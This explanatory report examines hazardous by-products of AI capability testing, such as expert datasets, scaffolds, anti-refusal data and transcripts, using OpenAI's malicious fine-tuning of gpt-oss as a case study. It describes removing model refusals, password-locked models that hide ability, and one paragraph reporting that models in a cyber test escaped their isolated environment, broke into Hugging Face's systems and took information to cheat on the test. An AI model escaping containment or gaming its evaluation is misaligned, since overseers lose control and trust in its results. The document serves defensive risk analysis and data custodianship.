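# Hazardous datasets, outputs and software left over from testing what AI models can do

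## What capability elicitation is and what it leaves behind

Capability elicitation means getting the best performance an AI model can reach on a task, by training it further, giving it tools, wording the request carefully or letting it try many times. AI developers and outside evaluators do this with powerful models, usually before release and mainly in biology, chemistry and cyberattack, where they want to know the worst that somebody could do with the model. The test results inform the decision whether to release the model and with what safeguards. The work also leaves behind training examples written by experts, software that lets the model act on its own, answer keys and records of successful attempts. Here, by-products are everything an elicitation leaves behind except the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

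### Why an ordinary test understates the danger

If a tester types a hundred hard questions into a chat window and counts the right answers, the count may be accurate, but only for the model with that wording, no tools and one try per question. An attacker has no reason to keep to those limits. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) points out that someone with technical skill could build an agent around a model for cyberattacks, and that the agent might do more than the same person could by chatting with the model. The template therefore treats the agent as a separate case to test.

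ARC-AGI-3, a harmless benchmark that tests reasoning in interactive puzzles, gives an idea of the size of the effect. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. The same model scored 99.9% with a custom adapter, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a similar 2024 finding by the evaluator METR that, on certain agent tasks, changing the elicitation affected the results much more than changing the model version did.

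Safeguards also hide capability, because public models refuse many dangerous requests and a refusal is scored like a failure. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, therefore asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training, to see what the models could do if the safeguards failed. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version meant for launch refused outright to do a task about getting past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. A "railfree" variant, which had no filters or learned refusals, set a new high score on the same task. A tester with only the launch version would have recorded a zero caused by refusal rather than inability.

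Elicitation does not establish an upper limit on what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that no principled method exists for telling whether a tester has got the most out of a model, so later fine-tuning or better software may turn a failure into a success. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, likewise judged current tests insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Evaluators therefore keep trying to elicit more, but the more closely a test imitates a capable attacker, the more the data, outputs and software it leaves behind resemble what such an attacker would want. Song and colleagues note that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share".

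### Training, scaffolds and transcripts

Weights are a large but otherwise ordinary computer file. Anyone who has the weights of a small translation model can load them on a laptop and translate menus offline, without asking permission. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. A general chatbot trained on two thousand recipes in a magazine's house style, for example, learns to write recipes in that style. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and gets a reward for good results. For example, it might fill in thousands of sudoku grids and earn a point for each correct one.

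Imitation and reinforcement learning leave different things behind. Imitation requires good written answers, while reinforcement learning needs only tasks and a reliable way to mark attempts at them. An answer key or automatic marker can therefore be as useful to the next trainer as a set of worked solutions.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a plan of work. For example, a scaffold might let a model read a calendar, look up trains and book a trip. A transcript is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results. If the model picked two wrong trains before finding the right one, the transcript would include those mistakes.

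### The by-products

| By-product | Who makes it | What a stranger could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration data: worked answers or procedures for a model to imitate | Subject experts, on staff or under contract | Read it as a manual, or fine-tune another model on it |
| Synthetic data: training examples that a model wrote or altered | The developer, with a strong model | Fine-tune another model on far more examples than experts could write by hand |
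| Task environments: simulated networks, laboratories or workspaces | Developers, government evaluators, specialist firms | Train another model by reinforcement learning, or practise in person |
| Answer keys and grading rubrics | The experts who write the test | Read off the right answers, or turn the rubric into a reward for training |
| Scaffolds | Engineers at the developer or evaluator | Connect a different model and run it |
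| Raw outputs: answers, designs, working code | The model under test | Use them directly, with no model at all |
| Transcripts of successes | The model and its scaffold, as the test runs | Follow the steps, or train another model to imitate them |
| Expert ratings: judgements of which outputs would work | Specialists who review the results | Separate the good outputs from the bad, or train an automatic grader |

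Academics, companies and governments all make material for these tests. Fifty-seven expert virologists co-developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory work, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that an industry-backed fund provided part of the support. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes two of OpenAI's newer biology tests. For one, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. An outside firm, Sequitur Research, ran the other in a simulated laboratory with benign organisms. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute ran models on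 it with their cyber safeguards switched off.

Not everything on the list is hazardous. The virology test deliberately leaves out overtly hazardous material, and most of what an elicitation produces is probably mundane. But in tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software and wrote a working exploit for it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* withholds the technical details because the flaw may still be unpatched in deployed systems. Even refusals can contain hazardous material. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it found that the model's refusals sometimes still contained part of the solution, so refused attempts need to be read before anyone labels them safe.

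### Information hazard and marginal risk

This kind of danger is called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm itself or enables someone to cause harm. Because the definition covers only true information, it excludes a model's confident but wrong laboratory advice, though such advice may be a nuisance or even an accident risk. Expert ratings are sensitive partly because a reader can use them to identify which outputs are true.

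Bostrom also classified such information by the form it takes, and several of these forms fit the table. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, and demonstration data or a working exploit would belong here. An idea hazard needs no details, because knowing that something is possible can be enough to start a capable person working on it. An attention hazard arises from pointing at something already public. A list of the tasks that most worry evaluators could do that, even without the answers, because it spares an adversary the search. Scaffolds come closest to a template hazard, in which people copy a way of working, although Bostrom's examples are firms' processes and bad role models.

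Information hazards vary in how much they matter, and the usual measure is marginal risk, the danger something adds beyond what is already available. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, applies this idea to the "additional or novel misuse risk" that a model introduces. It also warns that an attacker may already have better tools for the purpose. One can assess a dataset or a piece of software the same way, by comparing what a given person could do with and without it.

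The danger of a leaked file depends as much on who has it as on what it contains. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a state laboratory, a criminal group and a novice start with different capabilities. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. A leaked procedure could easily follow the same pattern, helping a beginner much more with planning than with laboratory work.

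### How strong models already are in biology

Marginal risk is measured against what existing models can already do, and that baseline has risen fast. SecureBio's published scores on the Virology Capabilities Test show this most clearly. In 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts that model at about 61%, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. That is nearly three times the expert average, which SecureBio now gives as 21.6%.

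Other tests show a similar lead over people. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests, and got 68% on World-Class Bio, which covers things only a handful of specialists know. SecureBio's public dashboard covers nine companies and more than three years. Scores no longer rise steadily. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than earlier models on World-Class Bio and on a molecular biology test, and SecureBio saw no sudden jump in capability. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that, on computer-based tasks with agents, models beat experts most clearly when the work is well documented and mostly code, and are closer to the experts' level when it takes biological creativity.

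The GPT-6.2 Astra scores leave out refused questions, so they measure what the model can do when it answers. A member of the public would get less from it. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, though recent gains are in the difficult tasks that in theory bear on real risk. There is also a large gap between any such score and an estimate of real-world risk, which is the subject of Turner's review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026).

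If a released model already answers most of the questions in a virology dataset, the dataset adds little for someone who wants the answers. Material that no model has seen keeps its value, and NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) observes that private datasets are becoming a main source of capability in biological AI. Scaffolds, however, become more useful to an outsider as public models improve, because a scaffold's performance depends on the model connected to it.

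### The claim and five questions

The by-products of an elicitation may be more dangerous than the fine-tuned model it produced. This claim needs testing, but there is a decent argument for it. A fine-tuned model is a single set of weights, tied to the abilities of the model it started from, and it needs hardware to run. The data that made it dangerous can be used to train a better model next year. A scaffold can be used with a new model the day it comes out, and an exploit can be used without a model.

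The counterargument is that a thief can use a fine-tuned model immediately, just by asking it questions. A dataset still has to be used to train a model, which takes expertise and money for computing, and a scaffold needs a sufficiently capable model that won't refuse the task. Which argument is stronger probably differs between by-products, so they have to be compared one by one, as they can be for OpenAI's tests of its open-weight gpt-oss models. Most of the comparison comes down to five questions, whose answers can later help set access tiers.

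1. Does it work with other models? Plain-text training examples usually do. A scaffold may, if its design does not lean on one model's quirks.
2. Can somebody use it without expertise or computing power? A finished exploit may ask little of its user. A reinforcement-learning environment asks for engineers and a budget before it yields anything.
3. What does it add to public knowledge? The comparison must include what current public models will answer, as well as textbooks and the internet. Collecting and checking scattered facts can add something even when every fact is public.
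4. How easily can somebody copy it? A rubric may fit in an email. A task environment that depends on special servers is harder to carry off, and weights are often very large files.
5. How long does it stay useful? An exploit loses most of its worth once users have installed the repair. A sound laboratory procedure has no repair, and may outlast many generations of models.

A high score on one question can make up for a low score on another, so adding up points would be a poor method. A short note that takes expertise to use, but is in no textbook and never goes out of date, could deserve more protection than a large collection any student could assemble.

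### Why nobody can recall a leaked file

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can still add a filter, close an account or withdraw the model after release. It has no comparable control over a leaked file. The owner may not notice the leak, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Deleting the original does not remove the copies, and people who hold copies need not disclose them. Even deleting every copy of a dataset would not remove what a model had already learned from it.

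Evaluators can improve their chances of detecting leaks. SecureBio puts unique markers called canary strings into its tests to help people find copies in training data and remove them. It also checks whether tasks have become public, and withholds the solutions to its private tests from the companies whose models it examines. However, a canary string works only while it stays attached to the test, and a thief can delete it or rewrite the text around it.

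Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, since an adversary who notices the effort may conclude that the secret is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Similarly, people who missed a file when it was released can learn from a public demand to take it down that it is worth having.

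A leak can also start with a model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS's summary of OpenAI's preliminary account, the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

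## Listing the by-products: OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own hardware. The larger model is about 65 gigabytes and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. OpenAI cannot recall an open-weight model after release, so it wanted to know beforehand what a determined attacker could do with it. Developers had usually estimated the risk by counting how often the released model refused unsafe requests, which shows little about how the model behaves after someone retrains it.

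Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes what they used in enough detail for an outsider to list most of the by-products, but it is much harder to establish where those by-products are now.

### The attacker OpenAI imagined

The imagined attacker has machine-learning skills, good reinforcement-learning software, the ability to collect dangerous data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Wallace and colleagues gave this attacker OpenAI's best training methods, which few real attackers could match. The evaluator METR, which reviewed the method and published its account in October 2025, notes that the assumptions do not cover a biology start-up that heavily retrains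 the model and then publishes the weights.

The team first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general ability intact. The team then trained the model to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. OpenAI also tracks whether models could speed up AI research, but the team left that out because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level.

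### The biology ingredients

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser while reasoning and gave it a mixture of datasets from very different sources, some of them public test sets. These included the biology questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test; cloning problems from LAB-Bench; BioLP-bench, which tests understanding of laboratory procedures; and the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. WMDP was designed to help developers measure such knowledge and remove it from models. OpenAI used its questions to make a model more capable, and anyone can do the same with a published test.

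Other datasets existed only inside OpenAI. One was a "tacit knowledge brainstorming dataset" made with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. Tacit knowledge is what people learn at the laboratory bench and rarely write down, so this is probably the training set that a custodian should look at first. OpenAI also had a biology translation set and multiple-choice questions on organic chemistry, which sound less hazardous.

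Early experiments showed that models lagged furthest behind experts at debugging protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. The team therefore had o3, a stronger OpenAI model, insert mistakes into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them. Since the protocols were already online, the new dataset mainly adds a record of where each mistake is.

The browsing data came from the training of Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports, so an inventory that covered only files created for the gpt-oss tests would miss it. Wallace and colleagues applied the anti-refusal data mixture to another OpenAI model, o4-mini, as well as to gpt-oss.

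### The hacking ingredients

For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program and retrieves a hidden string as proof. The challenges came from public competitions. Some were at high-school or college level, and the rest had not been sorted by difficulty. The team kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

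The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could also browse the web, where people post solutions to these challenges. To prevent cheating, the team had o3 search for every site that carried a solution or the source code for a challenge, and then blocked those sites. The blocklist is itself an easily overlooked by-product, which someone could use to find the solutions.

The team built another dataset by running an unreleased precursor of o3 on some of the challenges and keeping only the successful attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The team also tried having gpt-oss rephrase each message in its own words, so there are two versions of the transcripts.

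### How the fine-tuned model compared

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and scored lower than o3 on all the others. However, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published the same day, puts o3 first on the tacit-knowledge test too. On four tests run with SecureBio, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, even when DeepSeek had a browser.

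The maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss had only a small lead over other open models. It was roughly level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek at debugging published protocols, and indistinguishable from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen on long written questions about biological threats. Its only clear lead was on a new test called TroubleshootingBench, where even the unmodified gpt-oss beat the other models. Nobody had maliciously fine-tuned those models, and doing so would probably have narrowed the gap, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little marginal risk.

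The training barely improved the model's cybersecurity performance. Its scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within statistical noise, and stayed below o3's. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. No model completed a full attack unaided on any of five simulated networks.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

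### What the results imply for the data

So the fine-tuned weights were not especially dangerous by the standards of 2025. Whether the datasets are dangerous is a separate question, and three of the findings are relevant to it.

In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues note that building some of the biology datasets probably takes more expertise than a novice has. They thought this made the test stricter, because a real novice would do worse. It should also worry whoever stores the data, because a leak would give novices datasets they probably could not have built themselves.

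The other two findings suggest the opposite. Wallace and colleagues credit most of the biology gain to anti-refusal training and the browser, so the expert data can account for little of it. The model also still did worse than experts at debugging protocols, even though the researchers had built a dataset specifically for that task. However, they call their data small-scale and incomplete, and they don't report results for each dataset separately, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell what the Gryphon set contributed. Even if the data taught the model very little, a person might learn a lot from reading it.

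Training on transcripts of the successful hacking runs did not improve the model either, whether they kept their original wording or were rewritten in the model's own. The model failed mostly for general reasons. Despite extensive earlier training as an agent, it misjudged time limits, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. A model without that earlier training might learn more from the transcripts, but they would add little to public knowledge because they cover public puzzles, many of which already have solutions online.

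### TroubleshootingBench

OpenAI used TroubleshootingBench only for testing, so a list of training data would leave it out, but it may be the most sensitive text in the exercise. OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering to write down protocols they had personally used in the laboratory and that were not available online. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to significantly change at least several steps. They then wrote three questions for each protocol, each describing a mistake and the failed result, focusing on physical details such as how to homogenise tissue.

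The scientists submitted more than 100 protocols. After they checked one another's work, OpenAI kept 52, with 156 questions. Twelve independent experts answered one question per protocol, and OpenAI set its threshold for expert performance at the 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. Every model it tested in 2025 scored lower.

Most of the protocols may well be harmless, since Wallace and colleagues describe most of their tests as benign stand-ins for dangerous work. Outsiders cannot confirm this without a list of the organisms and methods involved. The rejected protocols, at least 48 of them, need a separate entry. OpenAI dropped them after a quality check, but a badly written protocol can be as hazardous as a clear one. Neither the paper nor the model card records what happened to them.

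### Who received what

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who has co-written research on AI agents that exploit software flaws, to review its method. According to OpenAI, they received an early draft of the paper, non-public details of the datasets and scaffolds, and an hour of questions with the team. METR says it received a detailed description of the data and the training tasks, and transcripts from tests of o4-mini, on which OpenAI had already tried malicious fine-tuning. The inventory should therefore include a second set of fine-tuned weights, which is easy to miss from the paper alone.

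METR does not list the datasets among the things it received, but it did receive the transcripts, which record a model answering test questions after OpenAI had trained it to be as dangerous as possible. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. OpenAI had METR remove a comparison between the published paper and the earlier draft because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR does not say whether it could keep the transcripts or had to delete them by some date.

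The review also created more by-products. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11. METR wanted training data closer to ProtocolQA, a test of debugging published protocols, and OpenAI responded with the protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. OpenAI also says it added a new debugging test after the review, free of material that models might have seen online, a description that fits TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI had asked only for recommendations about better elicitation or further tests that it could carry out within 14 business days, so advice about storing or deleting the results had no obvious place.

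SecureBio went further and tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss itself, giving it long design tasks and having experts probe it by hand. Those tests must have produced transcripts too, though OpenAI does not say who has them. Outside testing has continued, and in October 2026 SecureBio received unreleased variants of GPT-6.2 Astra about three weeks before the public launch.

Wallace and colleagues say they are not releasing the fine-tuned weights. They also considered whether publishing their method would help attackers, and decided that a high-level description was safe enough. They do not say what happened to the datasets or transcripts after the tests, or whether OpenAI deleted the weights or still has them.

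### How OpenAI's ratings have changed since 2025

When gpt-oss came out, OpenAI treated one product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and chemistry, and considered all its models well below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. By July, about a year after gpt-oss came out, OpenAI was treating all three models in a new family, including the cheapest, as High in both fields, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

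In September GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical", the level above High, in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The model remained at High in biology. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has the same two ratings and is also rated High in AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

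OpenAI has also become somewhat clearer about how it decides a model's biology rating. In 2025 METR complained that OpenAI had published no clear criteria for High, and OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds but did not share them. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model exceeded its indicative thresholds on three of four biology tests, so it treats the model as High as a precaution.

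TroubleshootingBench was one of the three. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% if refusals count as correct answers, and OpenAI is considering retiring the test because it may soon be too easy. It may also retire the unpublished set of 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge that it made with Gryphon. The unpublished protocols in a retired test would be just as useful to a thief as they were when OpenAI was still using it.

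The Critical rating matters for by-products because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches it, whether or not the company plans to release the model. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework to combine the safeguards for training and deployment. The measures in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) include stricter isolation, monitoring and encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. The overview mentions no equivalent protection for datasets or transcripts.

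If OpenAI repeated the gpt-oss exercise with a current model, the by-products would probably be more dangerous. The hacking data from 2025 contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, but GPT-6 Astra found several while OpenAI was testing it.

### The inventory form

A usable inventory needs five facts about each item: what it is, who made it, who holds a copy, what it contains and what happened to it. The maker can be a model, and the holders should include anyone outside the company who received the item. Contractors and reviewers who have promised to delete their copies should stay on the list at least until somebody confirms the deletion.

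The form below covers the gpt-oss tests. "Not public" means that OpenAI and its reviewers have not disclosed the fact in their accounts of the tests, though OpenAI could presumably fill in most of the gaps. If OpenAI is listed as a holder, it had the item during the tests.

| Item | Maker | Known holders | Contents | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned weights of gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | OpenAI; SecureBio tested the biology version, but its form of access is not public | Biology and cyber versions, trained not to refuse | Not released; storage or deletion not public |
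| Fine-tuned weights of o4-mini | OpenAI | OpenAI | An earlier trial of the same method | Not public |
| Public biology and chemistry tests | Outside researchers | Anyone | Questions from GPQA, WMDP, LAB-Bench and BioLP-bench | Already public |
| Tacit-knowledge training set | OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | OpenAI; Gryphon's copy not public | Practical laboratory knowledge; details not public | Not public |
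| Translation and organic chemistry sets | Not public | OpenAI | Biology translation; questions on names, reactions and molecules | Not public |
| Protocols with inserted errors | o3, from online protocols | OpenAI | Procedures and the place of each error | Not public |
| Browsing data | OpenAI, for Deep Research | OpenAI | Training material for web research; details not public | Not public |
| Anti-refusal data | OpenAI | OpenAI | Material for training a model not to refuse | Also used on o4-mini; later use not public |
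| 264 hacking challenges | Mostly competition organisers | Anyone, for the public challenges | Flawed programs with hidden strings | Originals public; OpenAI's compiled set not public |
| Successful hacking runs | A precursor of o3; reworded by gpt-oss | OpenAI | Transcripts of solved challenges, in two versions | Not public |
| Blocklist | o3, with a browser | OpenAI | Sites with solutions or source code | Not public |
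| TroubleshootingBench | Scientists with doctorates | OpenAI; authors' own copies not public | 52 protocols and 156 questions with answers | In use in September 2026; may be retired |
| Rejected protocols | The same scientists | Not public | At least 48 protocols | Not public |
| Gryphon tests | OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | OpenAI; Gryphon's copy not public | 60 multiple-choice questions; long written questions with marking rubrics | Multiple-choice set in use in September 2026; written set not public |
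| Transcripts from o4-mini | The fine-tuned model | OpenAI, METR and other reviewers | Records of its capability tests | Retention terms not public |
| Transcripts from gpt-oss | The fine-tuned model | OpenAI; SecureBio's copies not public | Records of biology and cyber tests | Not public |

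## Assessing training data: how much capability it carries into another model

OpenAI has not said what happened to most of the training datasets from the gpt-oss tests. That matters more if the datasets stay useful after the model itself is out of date. The argument that data outlasts weights has five steps:

1. A fine-tuned model stays at the level it had reached when its training ended.
2. Its dataset is mostly plain text, so anyone with a copy can train a different model on it.
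3. The second model gains a similar ability.
4. If the second model was stronger to begin with, it ends up more capable than the first.
5. Without the dataset, the second model would not have had the ability.

The first two steps need little testing. The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b was about as good at biology as o3 in August 2025, and the same file will be about that good in 2030. Its holder could add better tools or train it further, but would be starting from a 2025 model. However, anyone who holds the weights, including a thief, can also produce a dataset by asking the model thousands of questions and saving the answers, though it will contain only what the model learned, along with its mistakes.

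The other three steps are claims about how models learn. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers can safely publish both their data and their scores.

### Small datasets that raised maths scores

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and answer for each. They kept 1,000 examples, mostly hard ones from many fields, and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end graphics processors. It raised the model's score on AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American high-school math competition, from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score reached 56.7% when the team also made the model think for longer before answering.

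Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *LIMO* by training the same Qwen model on 817 examples, picked from tens of millions of candidate problems. The model's AIME score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. The two teams measured different starting scores for the same model, so their gains are not directly comparable. The 817 examples also improved the model's scores on Chinese school examinations, although none of the training problems were in Chinese.

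Training on larger datasets did not reliably produce better results. When Ye and colleagues trained the model on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a public collection, its AIME score fell to 6.5%. In the s1 experiments, a model trained on 1,000 examples picked at random scored 36.7%, solving four fewer problems than the model trained on the selected 1,000. Training on all 59,000 examples took 56 times as much computing as training on the selected 1,000, and the resulting model solved one more problem.

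Much of a small dataset's value lies in the selection of its examples. Teams that run elicitations often keep notes on which examples helped and which did not. Those notes could save a thief a lot of work, so they should have their own entry in the inventory.

### The same data in a newer model

Ye and colleagues also ran a nearly direct test of the fourth step. They trained an older Alibaba model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. The older model has the same design and number of parameters as the newer one, but Alibaba had trained it on poorer mathematical and programming data. After fine-tuning, the older model scored 10.0% on AIME and the newer one scored 57.1%.

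Someone who stole the 817 examples and waited to fine-tune the next Qwen model on them would have a model that solves more than half the problems, compared with one in ten for someone who stole the fine-tuned older model. The newer model scored 16.5% before any fine-tuning, but that explains little of the difference. This is only one comparison, between two models from one company.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried a much larger dataset on more models. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained R1, a model that reasons at length, and then used its outputs to improve smaller models. The longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the details. The team fine-tuned six models on 800,000 examples that it had generated with R1. Four of the six were Qwen models, and their AIME scores rose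 with size:

| Model trained on R1's outputs | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% |

The two Llama models come from Meta, so the data worked in models from two companies other than DeepSeek. The team also gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without R1's outputs. It reached only 47.0%, so the dataset improved that model more than a long and expensive training run did.

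There is less evidence from hazardous fields, but *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* reports that fine-tuning open models on a stronger model's text closed about 40% of a capability gap.

In all of these cases, the model that wrote the data was stronger than the one that learned from it, which weakens the argument. None of the six models in the table matched R1's 79.8%. A thief who waits for a stronger model may end up training it on examples from a weaker one, which could even make it worse, as NuminaMath did with Qwen. So the fourth step is most reliable for datasets whose content is still better than what the new model can produce. Work by human specialists may meet that condition for longer than text that o3 wrote in 2025.

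### Teaching new knowledge or bringing out old ability

Whether the fifth step holds depends on what the dataset did for the first model. Suppose a model reads German well but writes it too casually. A few hundred formal letters may be enough to correct that, because the model has already seen plenty of formal German. But no model can work out one company's telephone extensions, so it has to learn each of them from a list.

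Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues studied cases like the German-letter one under controlled conditions in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to perform well on tasks such as coding and mathematics only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. On tasks with long written answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations of one group of problems also recovered performance on others.

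The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. When the team used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, as demonstrations, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but never recovered their full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues also had an advantage over real testers, because they had hidden the ability themselves and so knew it was there. A real tester who sees a low score can't be sure whether the ability is hidden or was never there.

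The s1 dataset almost certainly brought out an ability the model already had. Only 53.6% of the dataset's answers were correct, according to an automatic grader, yet training on it nearly doubled the model's score. The model can't have been learning mathematical facts from answers that were so often wrong. Muennighoff and colleagues think that the model had seen plenty of reasoning in its original training, and that the 1,000 examples merely activated this ability. Ye and colleagues explain their own result similarly. Training on laboratory procedures with that many errors would work much less well.

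Data that only brings out abilities a model already has loses its value quickly, because developers are also working to bring out those abilities. In August 2025, six months after the LIMO paper, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which scored 95.8% and 92.1% on AIME 2024 without tools. Anyone could download either model for free, so the 817 examples that had raised Qwen's score to 57.1% were no longer worth stealing. OpenAI's transcripts of successful hacking runs have probably lost their value too, since they did not improve gpt-oss even in 2025.

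The data's effect will probably decay more slowly in hazardous fields, for two reasons. First, every developer trains for better mathematics because customers pay for it, but no responsible developer tries to make a public model better at planning a biological attack. Some ability may therefore stay hidden in one model after another until somebody brings it out. Second, developers train each new model to refuse dangerous requests, so anti-refusal data remains useful even though it adds no knowledge, as it was with both o4-mini and gpt-oss.

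Data that contains new knowledge stays useful even longer, because training a later model on more internet data won't teach it an unpublished laboratory trick. The model might infer the trick, or somebody may eventually publish it, but neither is certain to happen soon. If OpenAI's tacit-knowledge set consists of unpublished experience, it could be as useful to a model from 2028 as it was to gpt-oss.

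### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Biological models show more directly what data contributes, because some developers have deliberately left part of it out. The developers of ESM3, which generates proteins, and Evo 2, which models DNA sequences, removed viral data before training because they worried about misuse. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the effects. Without viral proteins, ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests related to viruses. Evo 2, trained without viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, performed poorly when predicting how well human viruses would function.

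Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, restored some of the missing data by fine-tuning Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. Afterwards the model predicted unfamiliar viral sequences somewhat better. On one task about a virus it had never seen, it scored about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.8 for a specialist tool.

The recovery was only partial. The model improved far more on the sequences it had trained on than on held-back sequences, where its lead over a control model trained on viruses that infect bacteria was not statistically significant. Even so, Black and colleagues left some details out of their published methods and did not release their code.

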